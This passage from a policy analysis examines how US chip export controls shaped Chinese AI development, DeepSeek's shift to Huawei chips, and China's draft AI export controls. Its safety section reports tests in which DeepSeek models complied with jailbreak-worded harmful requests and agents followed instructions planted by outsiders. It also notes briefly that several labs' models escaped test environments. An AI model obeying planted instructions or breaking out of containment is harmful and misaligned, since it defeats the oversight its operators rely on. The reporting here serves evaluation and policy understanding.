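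The evidence that the controls caused much of this gap is unusually good, because each step can be observed. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so its leading manufacturer fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Its 2026 figure depends on stockpiled and smuggled parts. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Some gap would exist without the controls, since Nvidia had a long start and better software.

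*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) provides a separate check, using satellite pictures of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on its roofs to estimate how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then combined this with Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were installed. Their estimate of the site's capacity is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This is rough, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

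Comparing single sites doesn't measure China's total computing power, which includes Nvidia chips bought before the rules tightened, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without better records of who buys it. An initiator that can't measure the total will find it even harder to tell how Chinese developers divide it.

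American policy could also narrow the gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

### How Chinese developers turned to Huawei

The controls also created demand for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* explains that Chinese developers have generally preferred Western chips when they could get them, because software for Chinese chips has been unstable and badly documented. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, and that DeepSeek was still running most of its services on Western hardware at the time.

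By late 2026 DeepSeek was helping to fix the software. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe how Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere, while DeepSeek supplies the engineering and the demanding work that Huawei needs to improve them. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, possibly 2027.

On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said the chips already handled large amounts of real user traffic. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's figures. Inputs averaged about 98,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), and half of all requests got their first word of output within 277 milliseconds. Each chip took in 929,600 tokens a second, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2 per cent of those, so only about 26,000 a second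 were new. These figures are for running a finished model, which is easier to do on Huawei's chips than training a new one.

Training is also moving to Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be about half of the chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

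The 2022 controls only partly explain this. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) traces the push for Chinese chips to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a list of companies that need special permission to buy American technology. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before that. But DeepSeek would have had much less reason to spend its engineers' time on Huawei's software if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

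The controls are therefore reducing some of the influence they depend on. A Chinese developer that runs everything on Chinese chips can ignore the next American restriction on chip sales. If Washington later wanted to reward safer Chinese projects with access to chips, the offer would also be worth less.

### Efficiency, open weights and copying

Scarcity pushed Chinese developers to get more from each chip. The clearest example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the H800 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls. The H800's main weakness was its slow links to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code to work around this and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. This work compensated for the feature that the controls had weakened, which is strong evidence that the controls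 prompted it.

DeepSeek's V3 also saves computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This is weaker evidence that the controls influenced its design, because Western developers with plenty of chips had adopted similar designs. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Every developer wants cheaper training, so the controls may have sped up work on efficiency without starting it.

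The link between chip controls and open-weight releases is even weaker. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the controls with the recent growth of open models that need little computing power. This is plausible because a company that lacks the chips to serve millions of foreign users can publish its model and let them run it themselves. But Meta was releasing open-weight models in 2023 with no shortage of chips. Beijing has also promoted open development for years to extend its influence abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Chinese companies would probably have released many open models without the controls.

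Developers short of computing power can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation. The stronger model's owner has already done the trial and error, so the copier can do less. An article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the American accusation that Moonshot built a "sophisticated internal platform" on American intellectual property to produce Kimi K3. In a letter, more than 20 American technology companies rejected the charge that Kimi rests on stolen material and said policymakers should not treat distillation as theft. If every major laboratory uses the technique, as the companies argued, the chip controls can't be the only reason that Chinese laboratories do, though they probably make it more tempting.

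Copying matters for steering because it makes the follower's AI resemble the leader's. A Chinese company that trains on records of an American agent at work will get another agent. If American companies moved to a more controllable approach that worked well, some of it might spread to China through copying, without any pressure. But a copier may reproduce the abilities and leave out the safeguards, particularly those outside the model, such as monitoring users.

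### More or less of the same kind of AI

Chinese companies have responded to the controls with cheaper, more efficient models, which they often publish, but they are building the same basic kind of AI as American companies. Moonshot, for example, is competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on agents. In December, Amazon (2026) compared its new model Ergo with several others. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on a test of automating office work with 73.3, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 69.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.5. On a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7, far behind the two American models, which scored 61.2 and 67.9.

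Chinese research outside large language models continues, but the largest Chinese developers have not moved their money there, as one would expect when the restricted input is one that every approach needs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the gap in computing power remained. In October 2026, AsiaOne still put American companies in the lead and credited the controls with helping to keep them there. The controls seem to have delayed China's progress and made it more frugal.

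American restrictions did steer hardware to some extent. Epoch AI found that Huawei designed one version of its newest chip around cheaper memory that it could get in large quantities, and meant it for the stage of a model's work that depends least on memory speed. The restrictions had made high-bandwidth memory expensive, so Huawei saved its scarce supply for another version. This is the best example in the rivalry of a targeted restriction changing the direction of a rival's investment. It worked because the rule applied to a specific component for which Huawei had a partial substitute. No rule has yet applied to anything specific to poorly controlled AI.

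Greater efficiency may make the danger harder to manage. If each chip can run twice as many agents, a fixed limit on chips allows twice as many in total.

### Whether scarcity reduced safety work

Independent tests have found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 harmful requests, worded to get past its safeguards, and it refused none of them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI also found that agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted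 by an outsider.

That last result bears directly on the idea that a state could discourage rivals from building agents by showing that it can hijack them. A test published in September 2025 showed that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, but Chinese developers kept competing to build better agents. However, a published test puts much less pressure on developers than an attack would.

A company's priorities seem to explain these weaknesses at least as much as its supply of chips. In the Cisco test, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model failed 96 per cent of the time on the same requests, although Meta had some of the world's largest stocks of Nvidia chips. OpenAI's o1-preview failed 26 per cent of the time. A developer with few chips might use them all on performance, but training a model to refuse harmful requests takes a small share of the computing power needed to build it, so even DeepSeek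 could probably have done more of it.

These tests cover models from 2024 and 2025, and CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in making Chinese products look unsafe. The tests also measure resistance to misuse better than they measure whether operators can stop a model that acts against their instructions. American models have done no better on this in some recent incidents. Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British test environment in 2026, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had far more computing power behind them, also broke out of their test environments.

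To find out whether scarcity reduced safety work, researchers would need to know how Chinese developers divided their computing power before and after October 2022. They could also compare companies that kept access to Nvidia chips abroad with companies that lost it. Developers in both countries keep such figures private. Chinese companies made most of their safety commitments after the controls began, but this is only weak evidence against a reduction, because making a commitment requires no computing power. The more worrying possibility is that scarcity limits work that needs a lot of computing power, such as training several versions of a model to see whether a safety method holds up. Outsiders would not notice if developers never ran those experiments.

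### Chinese models and American companies

Chinese companies have in turn changed what American companies do, apparently without any government planning it. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with open weights, strong reasoning and low prices. Eleven days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also called for leading American open models.

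Judging by the timing and Altman's own words, R1 probably helped cause OpenAI's change, or at least sped it up. OpenAI was also losing goodwill among developers, and Meta's open models had been putting pressure on it since 2023. OpenAI kept its main products closed, so it added a line of open models without giving up its existing business.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is a more recent case. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presents it as a rival to Chinese models and closed American ones. On Amazon's own programming test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6 but behind Opus 5.5 at 85.3. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo is meant to make programming faster and cheaper, but with trade-offs in performance and licence terms.

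Amazon gives a different reason for opening the weights. It says customers asked for control over where the model runs and how they adapt it. Amazon also makes money whenever customers rent its servers, whichever model they use. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes the launch of Ergo alongside a new chip-and-computing system as part of a race to sell much cheaper AI to businesses. These accounts are compatible, because Chinese companies had shown customers that a cheap, capable, open model was possible, and American customers then wanted one. Amazon reports that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven programming tests in its announcement, a category that matters mainly because the best-known alternatives are Chinese.

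Chinese competition led Amazon to offer Ergo, a cheaper and more open agent built for long tasks in software and business. This is better evidence of influence on a rival's choices than anything the chip controls produced, because it concerns how companies release AI as well as how much they build. A cheap product that customers could try for themselves had more influence than any threat. Its effect on safety is mixed. The companies that signed the letter on open weights argued that outsiders can examine open models and find faults in them, but nobody can withdraw a faulty model once it has been released. There is also no sign that competition moved Amazon toward tools that do less on their own.

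Some American reactions have favored restriction over openness. CEPA's article reports that the White House considered banning Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic opposed a ban but wanted limits on large-scale distillation and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whatever its country of origin. If Congress adopted such tests, Chinese competition would have helped make American AI more controllable as well. But a Chinese planner could hardly have counted on that, since the same models prompted calls for a ban, for testing and for leaving the industry alone.

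### China's draft export controls

China has now proposed its own restrictions. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission (商务部, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of these technologies in advance.

The draft is unusual in naming agents. According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, it would ban exports of high-performance agents made for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would restrict other agents that passed any of several thresholds, such as planning a chain of 20 or more subtasks with high accuracy or coordinating at least 60 agents at once. It would also restrict large models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's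 top ten. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about a thirtieth of the training threshold.

The draft leaves much unrestricted, including foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or app and technology that is already public. The ministry told Xinhua that companies could get automatic licences to release models as open source. The American rule of January 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to restrict exports of closed models, and it exempted open ones. China condemned that rule, but 21 months later it proposed similar restrictions and described them as following international practice.

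The ministry says its purpose is partly safety. It wants to keep AI that writes and alters malicious code away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and to ensure that AI stays under human control. A ban on exporting such software could help with the first aim but does little for the second, because the draft does not limit what Chinese companies build or use at home.

The draft is aimed more at keeping Chinese technology in Chinese hands. 南风窗 links the draft to Manus, a company that developed a popular agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict ways of designing stacked AI chips, and cites experts who spoke of preventing an outflow of core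 technology. China had already added AI technologies to the same list in August 2020, three weeks after an executive order by Trump, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Those additions covered the kind of recommendation software that TikTok uses, and gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok to an American buyer.

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. The revision may still be useful in bargaining, since Beijing can offer to relax rules it has just proposed. The public comment period ended four days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, though the timing could be a coincidence.

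There is little sign that China means to change what Americans invest in. Before the draft appeared, Jamison argued that Chinese export limits would drive foreign customers to American suppliers. The exemptions make this unlikely, because they leave open the two routes by which most foreigners use Chinese AI. AsiaOne reports that by July Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and others about tighter limits on foreign access, and that companies had warned such limits would hurt them abroad. The October draft is milder than those discussions suggested. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration within a week, according to 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.

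The thresholds for agents could nonetheless have a small steering effect. A Chinese company that wanted to install a closed system at a foreign customer's site would find it easier to sell one that planned 15 steps than one that planned 25, because only the second would need permission. No other measure in the rivalry so far places an extra burden on autonomy itself. But the company could avoid needing permission by publishing the more autonomous agent for anyone to download.
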